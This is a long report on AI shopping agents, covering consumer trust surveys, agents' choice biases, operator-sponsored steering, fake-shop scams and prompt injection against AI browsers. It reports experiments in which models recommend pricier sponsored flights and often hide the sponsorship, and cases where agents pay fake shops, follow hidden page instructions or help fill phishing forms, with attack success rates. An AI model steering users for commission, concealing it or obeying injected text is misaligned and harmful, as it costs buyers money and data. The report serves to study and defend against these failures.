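
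The payment company Adyen found much more enthusiasm, with 84% of retailers open to letting AI complete purchases for shoppers and 49% prioritizing the technology for the year ahead, according to Newswav. Both accounts could be accurate, because a shop can fear losing contact with its customers and still decide that avoiding AI agents would be worse. The interviews better explain merchants' reasons, but there are too few of them to show how common each worry is.

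### Who paid for the answers

Nearly all the organisations behind these surveys sell something related to agent shopping, and several found that consumers trust the kind of company they write for or belong to. NatWest reports that banks remain the trusted provider for holding money and making payments. PYMNTS, which covers the payments industry, found in *Shoppers Trust Banks Over Retailers to Let AI Buy* that consumers trusted payment providers more than merchants to make autonomous purchases. Accenture, writing for brands and retailers, found that people were more than twice as likely to trust an agent owned by a brand or retailer as one from an AI platform. Bain's *Retailers Have a Secret Weapon in AI-Powered Shopping* (2026) found that a familiar retailer's involvement would make Americans more comfortable.

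These results could all be genuine, because people in each survey compare a particular set of companies and each publisher chooses which result to put in the headline. Forrester found low trust whichever company supplied the agent.

Headlines can also overstate survey results. The Independent's *Almost half of UK consumers would trust AI to shop for them* covers Adyen's survey, but the 49% in a fuller version of the story refers only to people aged 28 to 43. The share among all adults may well be lower.

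Companies that publish these surveys may have a commercial interest in the results. Banks and card networks that sell protection benefit if people seem nervous, and marketing agencies that help brands prepare for agents benefit if people seem eager. The low figure for autonomous buying is more convincing because Accenture also found it, even though it advises companies to prepare for agents.

### What people say and what they do

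The logistics company Radial found that 58% of consumers were open to placing orders through an AI assistant but only 6% had done so, Chain Store Age reports. Before they use one, shoppers still have to find an agent, connect a means of payment and have a reason to change a habit that already works. Forrester gives the example of Apple Pay, which took more than a decade to get to where one in four US online adults had used it for a purchase in the previous three months.

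People may also be more cautious in a survey than in daily life. In the Consumer Reports survey, only 1% said they had used a financial service in which AI acted for them without following fixed rules, and most of those described ordinary automation such as overdraft protection, so almost everyone was judging something they had never tried. A shopper who objects to autonomous spending in principle might still let an agent reorder toothpaste, then allow a little more if that goes well. In Accenture's survey, 31% said that trying cheap, low-risk purchases would make them more comfortable with autonomous agents. NatWest's interviewees also said trust would grow gradually, though a single mistake could quickly damage it.

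In Ecommpay's *The agentic commerce trust gap*, 50.1% of 1,756 European consumers said they would not currently give an agent their card details. Yet most agent orders on Forter's network in late November took a route that may require those details. The people who used those agents could be the ones who never objected to sharing them.

That minority, nine per cent of American adults, is roughly 24 million people. The agent orders that Stripe recorded over the long Black Friday weekend came to about 90,000 worldwide, so orders could grow a hundredfold even if no reluctant shoppers changed their minds.

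## Whether shopping agents choose in the buyer's interest

Most people in Quad's survey said they would trust an agent less if brands' money influenced its recommendations. An agent can also choose badly when nobody is paying for influence. If asked to find size 8 running shoes for at most £150, it could overlook a cheaper listing for the same pair, which is an error. It could also pick a pair because the shop put it in the top row or called it a bestseller, which is a bias in how the agent reads listings. The agent's operator, the company that runs it, has a conflict of interest if it earns a commission on the sale, because the agent could recommend a pair for that reason. Better models may make fewer errors, but they don't remove this conflict.

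### Simple errors

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues tested agents in a mock online shop. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, with prices, star ratings and review counts. The products came from Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The agent received a screenshot and a request to choose something that would suit a typical person. The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

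All three almost always followed a stated budget, colour or brand. They did worse when they had to find a difference between listings themselves. When the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time. When one listing had a rating 0.1 stars higher than the others, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 29% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 15%. In their explanations, some agents treated a lower price as a display error or the gap as too small to matter.

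These errors were rarer with newer models and larger differences. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, missed a 1% discount more than 63% of the time. On a £139 pair of shoes, that mistake would cost the buyer only £1.39.

Errors harm the buyer more when the agent has to search. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer had an agent that searched for restaurants, asked the restaurants' own agents about menus and facilities, received offers and paid for one. A meal counted as worth twice its average price if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. The customer's benefit was that value minus the price paid.

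When the agents received only the three best-matching restaurants, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit. With an ordinary keyword search, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced the total benefit by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few restaurants, no matter how many they could see. The researchers suspect that conversations with unsuitable restaurants filled the agents' working text and produced poor early offers, which the agents accepted.

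Nobody in that market paid the customers' agents to favour a business, so the losses came from mistakes. Those mistakes also weaken one of the main arguments for shopping agents, that software can compare far more products than a person has time to read about.

### What a place on the page is worth

To measure bias, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of the shop page in each category. They shuffled the products, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" at random. They then fitted a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice. The model gives each product a weight based on its features and its place on the page. The chance that the agent picks a product is that product's weight divided by the total for all eight.

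When Claude Sonnet 4 chooses among eight identical products, it picks the one in the second place of the top row 27% of the time and the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time. These percentages are calculated by giving each place a weight, starting with 1 for the bottom right corner. The top row multiplies a product's weight by 3.4 and the second column multiplies it by 1.75, so the second place in the top row has a weight of about 5.9. The eight weights add up to 22, and a product's chance of being picked is its weight divided by that total. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the second place in the top row therefore makes a sale about six times as likely.

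The published estimates give the chances below. An agent with no position bias would pick each product 12.5% of the time.

| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first | 11.5% | 37.4% | 13.1% |
| Top row, second | 27.0% | 12.4% | 8.1% |
| Top row, third | 23.4% | 12.0% | 20.1% |
| Bottom row, fourth | 4.5% | 4.3% | 12.1% |

Favouring the top row can be reasonable, because shops often put their most relevant products there. The differences between columns are harder to justify. The second place in the top row is the best on the page for Claude Sonnet 4 and the worst in that row for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

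Position bias can cost the buyer money when the products differ. According to the fitted model, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could more than double its price, and Claude Sonnet 4 would still choose it as often. The seller could raise the price by 91% with GPT-4.1 and by 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Telling the agents to ignore a product's position had no significant effect on the bias in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and only weakened it in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The bias also persisted when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain list of product data, much like what a merchant's connection might supply. Cleaner data alone would therefore not remove it.

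Bansal and colleagues found less position bias. In their market, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, whatever its position in the search results. Two of those models had shown a clear bias in the mock shop, so the setting probably matters. A list of three is easier to read than a grid of eight, and the agents could question each business before choosing.

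Every model in the simulated market strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. This does no harm if later offers are no better, but if agents shopped this way in real markets, a business could gain more by answering quickly than by lowering its prices.

### Whether newer models do better

Companies have since released newer versions of all these models. In a later poster, also called *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues added Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Position effects still differed between models, "Sponsored" labels still reduced the chance of a sale, and endorsements by the platform still increased it. The poster gives no figures for the size of these effects, which may have shrunk.

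Reasoning before answering does not reliably stop a model from favoring options because of where they appear. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), this position bias grew stronger in all four small open models tested when they explained their reasoning before choosing, and in one it changed direction. Larger models may respond differently.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) covers more recent models and a different weakness, confirmation bias, which is the tendency to favour evidence for a view one already holds. The researchers measured an effect of 42 to 44 percentage points in two GPT-5.6 models but detected none in Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 5. This is only indirect evidence about what an agent would buy, but it suggests that a newer model is not necessarily free of such biases.

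### What sellers can gain from a few words

Shops and sellers control much of what an agent reads. In the mock shop, the platform's "Overall Pick" endorsement had the strongest effect of any label. It raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered the chance from 10% to between 8% and 9%. Advertising could still be worthwhile for the seller if it included a place in the top row.

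Allouah and colleagues also tested whether a seller could gain by rewriting a product's title. They picked one product at random in each category and asked another AI model to suggest a more appealing title without inventing features. They gave the model the product's features, a picture of the page and the sales of all eight products. They then ran 200 trials with the old title and 200 with the new one, and changed nothing else.

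The new title for a desk mat from the brand Aothia added the word "Large" and moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" closer to the front. The mat's share of purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points with GPT-4.1, 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4, and 2 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the last increase could have been chance. Most rewrites had less effect. Only a quarter of the combinations of product and model showed a significant change, and each product's title was rewritten only once.

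A clearer title can help the buyer if it brings out a feature the agent had missed. But the desk mat was no better after the rewrite, and its extra sales came from competitors whose titles had stayed the same. A seller who can test hundreds of titles against a popular agent has an advantage over one who can't. Marketers call this kind of work generative engine optimisation.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much such wording is worth in money. They showed agents two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to one of the descriptions. They then raised that product's price in steps until the agent chose it only half the time, and took the total increase as the value of the sentence. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude Sonnet and Haiku.

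Six of the wordings or comparisons tested each won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, but the extra amount an agent would pay because of them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. On $100 headphones, an agent might pay between $1.60 and $21.40 extra, depending on the sentence used.

Some of this is reasonable. The fact that 10,000 customers chose a product is useful if true, though an agent that sees only the listing cannot check it. The effect of rewording the same fact is harder to defend. One product carried the sentence "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". These mean the same thing, yet the agents put one of the highest values in the study on the more positive version.

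These experiments used short descriptions and simple choices, so their exact prices may not apply in a real shop. The general finding is better supported, because *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* also found that prices, ratings and psychological nudges substantially changed agents' choices in a more realistic web shop.

False claims can also influence agents' choices. When Bansal and colleagues gave some restaurants invented awards, certificates and customer numbers, GPT-4o and two small open models made more payments to those restaurants, but the claims had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some sellers may go further and attack the agent by hiding instructions to it in a listing.

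### When the operator earns more from one choice

An operator can influence recommendations much more directly than a seller can, because it writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Users normally do not see these instructions. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged them to favour airlines that paid the operator a commission, but did not order them to. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at little more than half the price.

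Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users whose jobs suggested a high income and 49% of those whose jobs suggested a low one.

In another test, the user asked the assistant to book a specific flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in at least 88% of cases. The models rarely lied about the flights, but they often failed to disclose the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 left it out 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98% of the time. A model that recommends sponsors relatively rarely can therefore still often fail to disclose the sponsorship when it does.

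*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated parts of this work on ten open models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, with individual rates from 17% to 81%. GPT-4o recommended it 45% of the time, compared with about 71% in the original study. The paper attributes this drop mainly to changes OpenAI made to the model between the two tests.

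The replication also shows how easily such measurements go wrong. Another AI model read each answer and judged whether it recommended the sponsor. At first, the limit on that model's output was too low for it to finish its reasoning, and the researchers' software recorded every unfinished judgment as "unclear". The share of answers recommending the sponsor appeared to be 4.7% until they raised the limit.

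Asking for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation almost eliminated the problem. The open models' share of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1%, and the two OpenAI models' share fell to zero. The table shows the two prices side by side, which makes the expensive flight hard to justify. But users have to know to ask for the table, and two similar flights are easier to compare this way than two pairs of running shoes. If an agent buys while its user is asleep, it could also make the table without anyone reading it before the purchase.

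These experiments show what models tend to do when an operator encourages them to favour sponsors. They are not evidence that any operator of a large shopping agent gives such instructions.

Sponsored persuasion also works on people. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI assistant helped people choose eBooks. It was one of two experiments with 2,012 participants in total, according to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). People chose sponsored books much more often when the chatbot argued for them than when the books had prominent places in search results. Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Those who had used the chatbot were not significantly less likely to keep their book than the others, so the experiment did not show that persuasion had left them worse off. However,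 the sponsored books had been picked at random, and choosing between a book and $1 is a rough test of whether someone likes the book.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* uses simulated shoppers to study whether an agent's questions can also influence shoppers. For example, an agent that asks about cushioning but never about price could lead a shopper towards expensive shoes without saying anything false.

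### Advertising in the main assistants

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares the operators' published policies as of May. OpenAI was testing advertisements below ChatGPT's answers for eligible users of its free and cheaper "Go" plans, and showed none on its other paid plans. Google could place advertisements above, below and, in some countries, inside AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Microsoft sold advertisements in Copilot and said it kept them separate from the ordinary answer. Meta said it might use people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertisements elsewhere on its platforms.

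Anthropic promised that conversations with Claude would have no advertisements or unrequested product placements, and that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers. That promise concerns Anthropic's own assistant, but a travel site that builds an agent on a Claude model writes its own system prompt. Wu and colleagues simulated this situation.

OpenAI makes a narrower commitment. Goodie, a marketing firm, quotes OpenAI's head of advertising, David Dugan, on the principles of "answer independence, privacy, and user control". Answer independence means that advertisers can pay for space near an answer but not for a recommendation within it. OpenAI began testing advertisements in January 2026, and Maier and colleagues cite reports that within six weeks they were generating revenue at an annual rate of about $100 million.

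An operator can also earn commissions without showing any advertisements. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in 2025, it charged merchants a fee on completed purchases and said that the fee did not influence product results. It also said that, when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT considered whether each one offered Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. OpenAI presented this as a benefit to users, who can gain from a quick checkout, but it also directed shoppers towards merchants that paid OpenAI. Shoppers could not tell from a single recommendation whether a merchant had been favoured for their convenience or for OpenAI's fee.

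Outsiders can check fairly easily that advertisements are kept in a separate box, but it is much harder to check that payment has not influenced the answer itself. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* found no public documentation of a working system that auctions places inside the text of an answer, but *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) shows one way to build such a system. Its method identifies parts of a model that affect how readily it recommends particular brands, and strengthens them for the advertisers that pay. Neither a label on the page nor an instruction in the system prompt would reveal this influence.

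A model may also favour its maker's products when no advertiser is involved. The technology publication Latent Space asked leading models for recommendations in 161 product categories. For coding agents, Anthropic's models tended to recommend Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's tended to recommend its Codex, and Meta's Muse recommended Muse Code, though there were exceptions, including GPT models that recommended Claude. The companies may not have intended this, since a model may have seen more text about its maker's products.

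### Steering towards a payment method

Reuters reported the banks' warning about payment steering without citing an actual case, and none of the experiments above tested for such steering. The experiments measured agents' choices of products, flights and restaurants, so they support the warning only indirectly.

If an operator's system prompt favoured the operator's own digital wallet, models might well comply, and many would not mention the reason. Most models complied in Wu and colleagues' experiment with sponsored airlines.

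Steering could also happen without a commercial motive. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to put price first, the agents became far more sensitive to price and gave less weight to ratings and endorsements. An agent with the same instruction might also give little weight to chargeback rights, unless its user or operator had told it to value them.

Bain's *How card issuers and banks can avoid being shut out* reports, however, that credit and debit cards are for now the payment methods shoppers prefer when they buy with AI. ChatGPT now leaves checkout largely to merchants and their partners, as American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce* notes, so merchants may have more influence over the payment method than the AI company does. According to American Banker, the card networks also want agents to use cards and are making it easier for customers to pay without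 leaving an AI assistant. The consultant Richard Crone complained there that Visa was serving AI companies before banks and retailers. Issuers may dislike that arrangement, but shoppers who use it still pay by card.

Researchers could test the banks' claim fairly cheaply. They could ask an agent to buy shoes that can be paid for by card or bank transfer, first at equal prices and then with a discount for the transfer. They could then repeat the test with a system prompt that mentions a fee for the operator, and record whether the agent tells the user what protection each method provides. Agents could plausibly steer buyers towards payment methods with weaker protection, but the size of that risk will remain unknown until someone runs such tests.

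### Measuring an agent's loyalty

Consumer Reports and Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab have begun to ask how to tell whether an agent is loyal, meaning that it acts in its user's best interest. Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* summarises a public discussion they held with Stripe, Visa and Skyfire. The companies described ways to identify agents and record what users had authorised. Stanford's Dazza Greenwood pointed out that loyalty, by contrast, is "not yet formally defined or measured". Ginny Fahs of Consumer Reports added that advertising and product placement already distort the information that agents read. The two organisations continue this work through a project called LoyalAgents.

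Technical standards for payment do not ensure that an agent chooses in the buyer's interest. A signed mandate can prove that a shopper allowed an agent to spend up to £150 on size 8 running shoes. If the agent pays £149 for a pair that another shop sells for £120, it has kept to the mandate but served the shopper badly.

Shopping rarely has one correct answer, so a single score for an agent's loyalty to the buyer would be hard to interpret. Existing experiments suggest three separate tests. A tester can look for errors by offering choices in which one product is clearly better. To look for bias, the tester can reorder the products or rephrase the same facts and see whether the choice changes. To look for the operator's influence, the tester can compare the same agent's choices with and without a commission. An outsider can run the first two tests on a finished agent, but the third may need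 the operator's cooperation, because outsiders cannot normally see or change the system prompt.

Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards that would show how each agent responds to price, ratings, position and endorsements, instead of ranking agents from best to worst. Buecheler and colleagues released their materials so that others can measure how much particular claims affect new models' choices. Anyone who publishes such results would have to update them often. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release, the model went from slightly favoring the bottom row of the mock shop to favoring the top row, and the desk lamp and toilet paper it chose most often also changed.

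## Scams aimed at the agent: fake shops and hidden instructions

An agent that takes no commission and compares prices perfectly can still lose its user's money if a criminal deceives it. In a purchase scam, the buyer willingly pays for goods that do not exist or never arrive. The criminal normally has to persuade a person, with a copied logo, a steep discount or a countdown clock. When an agent does the shopping, the criminal has to deceive software instead, and the user may never see the shop.

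A criminal can scam a shopping agent by getting a fake shop into the search results it reads, or by luring the shopper to the shop with an advertisement and relying on the agent to pay without noticing anything wrong. A criminal can also hide instructions in a web page so that the agent does something its user never requested. An agent that resists hidden instructions well may still buy from a fake shop, because an ordinary fake shop doesn't contain any.

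### Copies of British shops in ChatGPT's answers

Ask Silver discovered through its users that ChatGPT and similar services were recommending copies of real shops, according to National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*. Ask Silver is a free British service that uses AI to check screenshots of suspicious advertisements, messages and websites, and tells users what warning signs to look for. It announced the finding with National Trading Standards, which handles national and regional consumer protection enforcement in England and Wales.

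The announcement lists five fake shops. Four used the name of the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley in their web addresses, with small changes such as an added "London" or "UK". The fifth appears to have added a letter to the name of Dunelm, a homeware chain. The shops took payment for products that never arrived.

*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes copies of a defunct website. A closed shop is convenient to imitate because people still search for its name and no working official site competes with the copy.

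Ask Silver has screenshots of the sites and of conversations with AI, but it did not run a planned test and has no count of how often ChatGPT gave a safe answer to the same kind of question, so the finding doesn't provide an error rate. National Trading Standards says the sites were getting "hundreds of visitors per day" through AI recommendations. It doesn't explain how the visits were counted, whether the figure is for each site or all of them together, or how many visitors paid.

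In a response reported by Tom's Guide in June 2026, OpenAI referred to "a small number of potentially deceptive sites". That may be accurate, but one fake shop can take money from many people.

### Whether criminals "poisoned" the model

National Trading Standards blames poisoning, in which criminals plant documents in the text that a model learns from. It cites a 2025 study by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, which found that a fairly small number of documents can create a hidden weakness in even the largest models. The study is good evidence that poisoning is possible, but not that anyone poisoned ChatGPT to promote fake shoe shops.

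Web search is a simpler possible explanation. ChatGPT can search the web while it answers a shopping question, so a fake shop that ranks well can appear in the answer even if it was never in the training data. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that scammers design and position bogus sites so that AI search tools will pick them up. An expert it quotes calls this "AI content poisoning", although it need not involve a model's training. F-Secure, a security company, found that a scam shop had gained some credibility by advertising with a news outlet and had then appeared in AI shopping tools.

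An AI company can block a bad search result as soon as someone reports it, but removing a document's influence from a trained model is much harder.

### How often chatbots recommend risky shops

Podqi, which sells anti-counterfeiting services to brands, ran a larger and more systematic test in September 2026. It put the same questions about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset, to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service. The questions were about where to find online shops, alternative sellers and regional sites. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) gives the results for all 6,795 answers.

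Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without a warning, and 9% told the shopper to avoid it. So about 5% of all answers, or roughly 350, recommended a risky site.

Podqi defined "risky" broadly, to cover shops that impersonated a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses. An abandoned address can't take anyone's money today, but a criminal could buy it later and set up a fake shop, and a chatbot that still recommended the address would then send shoppers there. Counting these addresses as a risk is reasonable, but it makes the total larger than the number of active scams. Podqi also benefits if brands worry about the problem.

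The chatbots gave risky addresses most often when asked about regional sites and international delivery, in 16% of answers. They sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for smaller ones.

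Antipov adds that the share of risky answers fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month. Google and OpenAI said they were still improving accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity cited its strong results in independent tests and acknowledged that no service is perfectly accurate.

Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports a lower rate, with malicious links in 1.7% of responses. The security company asked four chatbots about the login pages of some of the world's largest banks and retail brands, and received 2,905 responses containing 20,706 links. The two rates are compatible, since Netcraft asked only about big brands and did not ask where to buy things.

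Neither company recorded real purchases. Podqi wrote its questions in advance, and many shoppers would ask something easier, such as which running shoes suit flat feet. Its rates therefore don't measure the share of agent orders that go to fake shops.

### Why checking the agent does not check the shop

Much of the industry's work on agent payments is meant to verify that an agent is genuine and acts for a real customer. Examples include the framework that Visa, Mastercard and Ant International announced in September and the "Know Your Agent" checks that NatWest wants. These checks protect shops and banks from criminals who pose as a shopper's agent, but shoppers can't use them to find out who runs a shop.

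Suppose the agent orders the size 8 running shoes for £139 from a copy of a well-known shoe shop. The shoes never arrive, although every check on the payment succeeds. The agent proves its identity, and the people behind the fake shop have every reason to accept it. The issuer sees a verified agent, the right cardholder and an ordinary amount. If the issuer sends a 3-D Secure challenge, the shopper approves it because they did ask for shoes. A signed mandate would also match the order.

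Somebody has to check the seller separately, and the merchant's bank or payment processor normally does so when it opens the shop's account. But a criminal can get around this check by applying in the name of a real company, taking over an honest shop's account or asking for a bank transfer instead. An account also doesn't prove that the shop is the brand it resembles, because a company with genuine registration papers can copy another company's website.

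The audit trail the six banks want could help here. If it recorded which brand the agent was trying to buy from, the issuer could compare that with the name on the merchant's account. A mismatch would not prove fraud, because many honest shops take payments under a different name, but it could be a reason to check with the shopper.

### Agents that paid a fake shop

In August 2025, the security company Guardio published tests of Comet, Perplexity's AI browser (The Hacker News, 2025). An AI browser has a built-in agent that can read pages, click links and fill in forms. In *Scamlexity*, Guardio describes how its researchers used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and asked the agent to buy an Apple Watch.

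In some runs, the agent put the watch in the basket, filled in the address and card details saved in the browser, and completed the purchase without asking. In others, it refused or asked the user to finish the checkout. Guardio doesn't say how many runs ended each way, so the test shows the mistake was possible but not how common it was. Google's standard warning system for dangerous sites was switched on in the browser, but it didn't block the shop.

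The test started with the shopper already on the fake site, so it measured whether the agent would notice a scam that its user had missed. Podqi instead measured whether a chatbot would send the user to a fake site in the first place. An agent that searches, chooses and pays could make both mistakes in a single purchase.

Guardio also sent Comet an email claiming to be from an investment manager at the American bank Wells Fargo. The sender's address had no connection to the bank, and the link led to a fake login page that criminals were using for phishing at the time. Comet marked the email as a task from the bank, opened the link and helped the user fill in the login form. The user still controlled the password, but had not seen the suspicious address and had reason to think the agent had checked the message.

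These are old results for a fast-moving technology, and Guardio sells protection against scams. A newer test suggests the problem persists, though it affects some models much more than others. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports on 6,156 shopping runs with nine AI models. The models bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, but Claude Opus never did. If each model had an equal share of the runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average.

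An obviously fake deal is a fairly easy test for an agent. A careful criminal would copy a real shop and charge believable prices. According to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026), scammers now use AI to make convincing copies of real shops, and agents often can't tell the difference. Kathy Stokes, who works on fraud prevention at AARP, said that the technology "takes every red flag out of the equation", including bad grammar. People have therefore lost some of their usual clues too, so the weakness is not unique to agents.

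### How hidden instructions work

Prompt injection means placing text where an AI agent will read it so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. The text may be invisible to a person looking at the same page.

The attack works because a language model receives the operator's system prompt, the user's request for size 8 running shoes and the contents of a shop page together as text. Developers train models to treat the page as information and the request as an instruction, but a model can misjudge which is which. Traditional software usually keeps commands and data apart more strictly.

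Shopping agents are particularly exposed because they read text from unvetted shops, sellers and reviewers and can act on it. Anthropic lists opening web addresses, filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files among the actions an attacker could exploit. After an attack, an agent with only a search tool might recommend the wrong shoes, while one with a saved card could also buy them.

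In its third test of Comet, Guardio hid instructions in a page that looked like a routine check that the visitor is human. The agent followed them and downloaded a file. The file was harmless, but a criminal could have used malicious software instead.

An attack on one page can also expose data from other sites. Since 1995, browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. A shoe shop open in one tab cannot read the email open in the next, but an agent working across both tabs can. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers tested seven AI browsers and found four in which hidden instructions on one page could make the agent read data from other sites. For a shopper, that data could include old orders or one-time codes in an inbox.

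The weakness also affected larger products. In June, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company LayerX had got several AI browsers, including Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, to reveal login details.

### What developers report about their own models

Some AI companies publish an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants. A lower rate is better for the user. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and later articles in The Decoder and VentureBeat cover Anthropic's results. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) covers OpenAI's.

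| Model and date | Test | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Anthropic's browser test | 8.0% for the model alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th; 57.1% by the 200th with safeguards | VentureBeat |
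| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Anthropic's browser test | 31.5% before safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser test with 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | OpenAI's test of instructions in outside content | About 2.9% | Cross |

The recent figures are much better than the older ones. On Gray Swan's test, the rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. The browser figures fell from 31.5% to zero, but this drop is harder to interpret because the earlier figure leaves out the safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes it as the company's most robust model yet on an outside test of prompt injection.

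Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. Against Opus 4.5, the measured success rate rose from 4.7% for a single attempt to 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two rates would have been 38% and 99%. The model seems to have resisted some attacks however often the attacker tried, and been quite vulnerable to others.

A criminal can privately test many attacks on the same agent that shoppers use, then publish only one that works. The average success rate across a large set of test attacks doesn't predict how often that chosen attack would succeed. Guardio points out that a scammer who used to deceive people one at a time may only need to break one model.

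Even when a test finds no failures in 129 cases, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 2.3%, by a standard statistical rule that divides 3 by the number of cases. The rule assumes that the cases are a random sample of what the agent will meet, but criminals look for cases that the testers left out. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

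*FrontierBreach*, by PromptArmor, which sells AI security, supports that caution. It reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The test covers office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio, so the attacks' success rates may not carry over to shopping.

Companies also differ in how much they publish about injection tests. In a comparison from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported results for four kinds of use, including browsing. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks through connected services such as email, and Google published no injection figure for its Gemini 3 models. Meta published no safety document for a closed model, though its open tools included a test with 97 agent tasks. Shoppers therefore could not have compared agents on this point. OpenAI's October figure for GPT-6 Sol adds some information,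 but it comes from OpenAI's own test and can't be ranked against Anthropic's numbers.

None of these scores measures whether an agent would buy from a fake shop. A shop that copies a real brand and takes payment in the usual way contains no hostile instruction for the agent to resist, so an agent that buys there is still doing what its user asked.

### Defences inside the agent

An agent could check the seller before it pays. National Trading Standards advises shoppers to check for misspelled web addresses, details of a registered company, independent reviews, and clear delivery and returns policies. Software can do all of these checks. F-Secure wants AI shopping tools to compare several sources before they recommend an unfamiliar shop and to give more weight to warning signs. It argues that OpenAI's Shopping Research feature, which OpenAI says it trained on trusted sites, clearly lacks a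 live connection to good scam databases.

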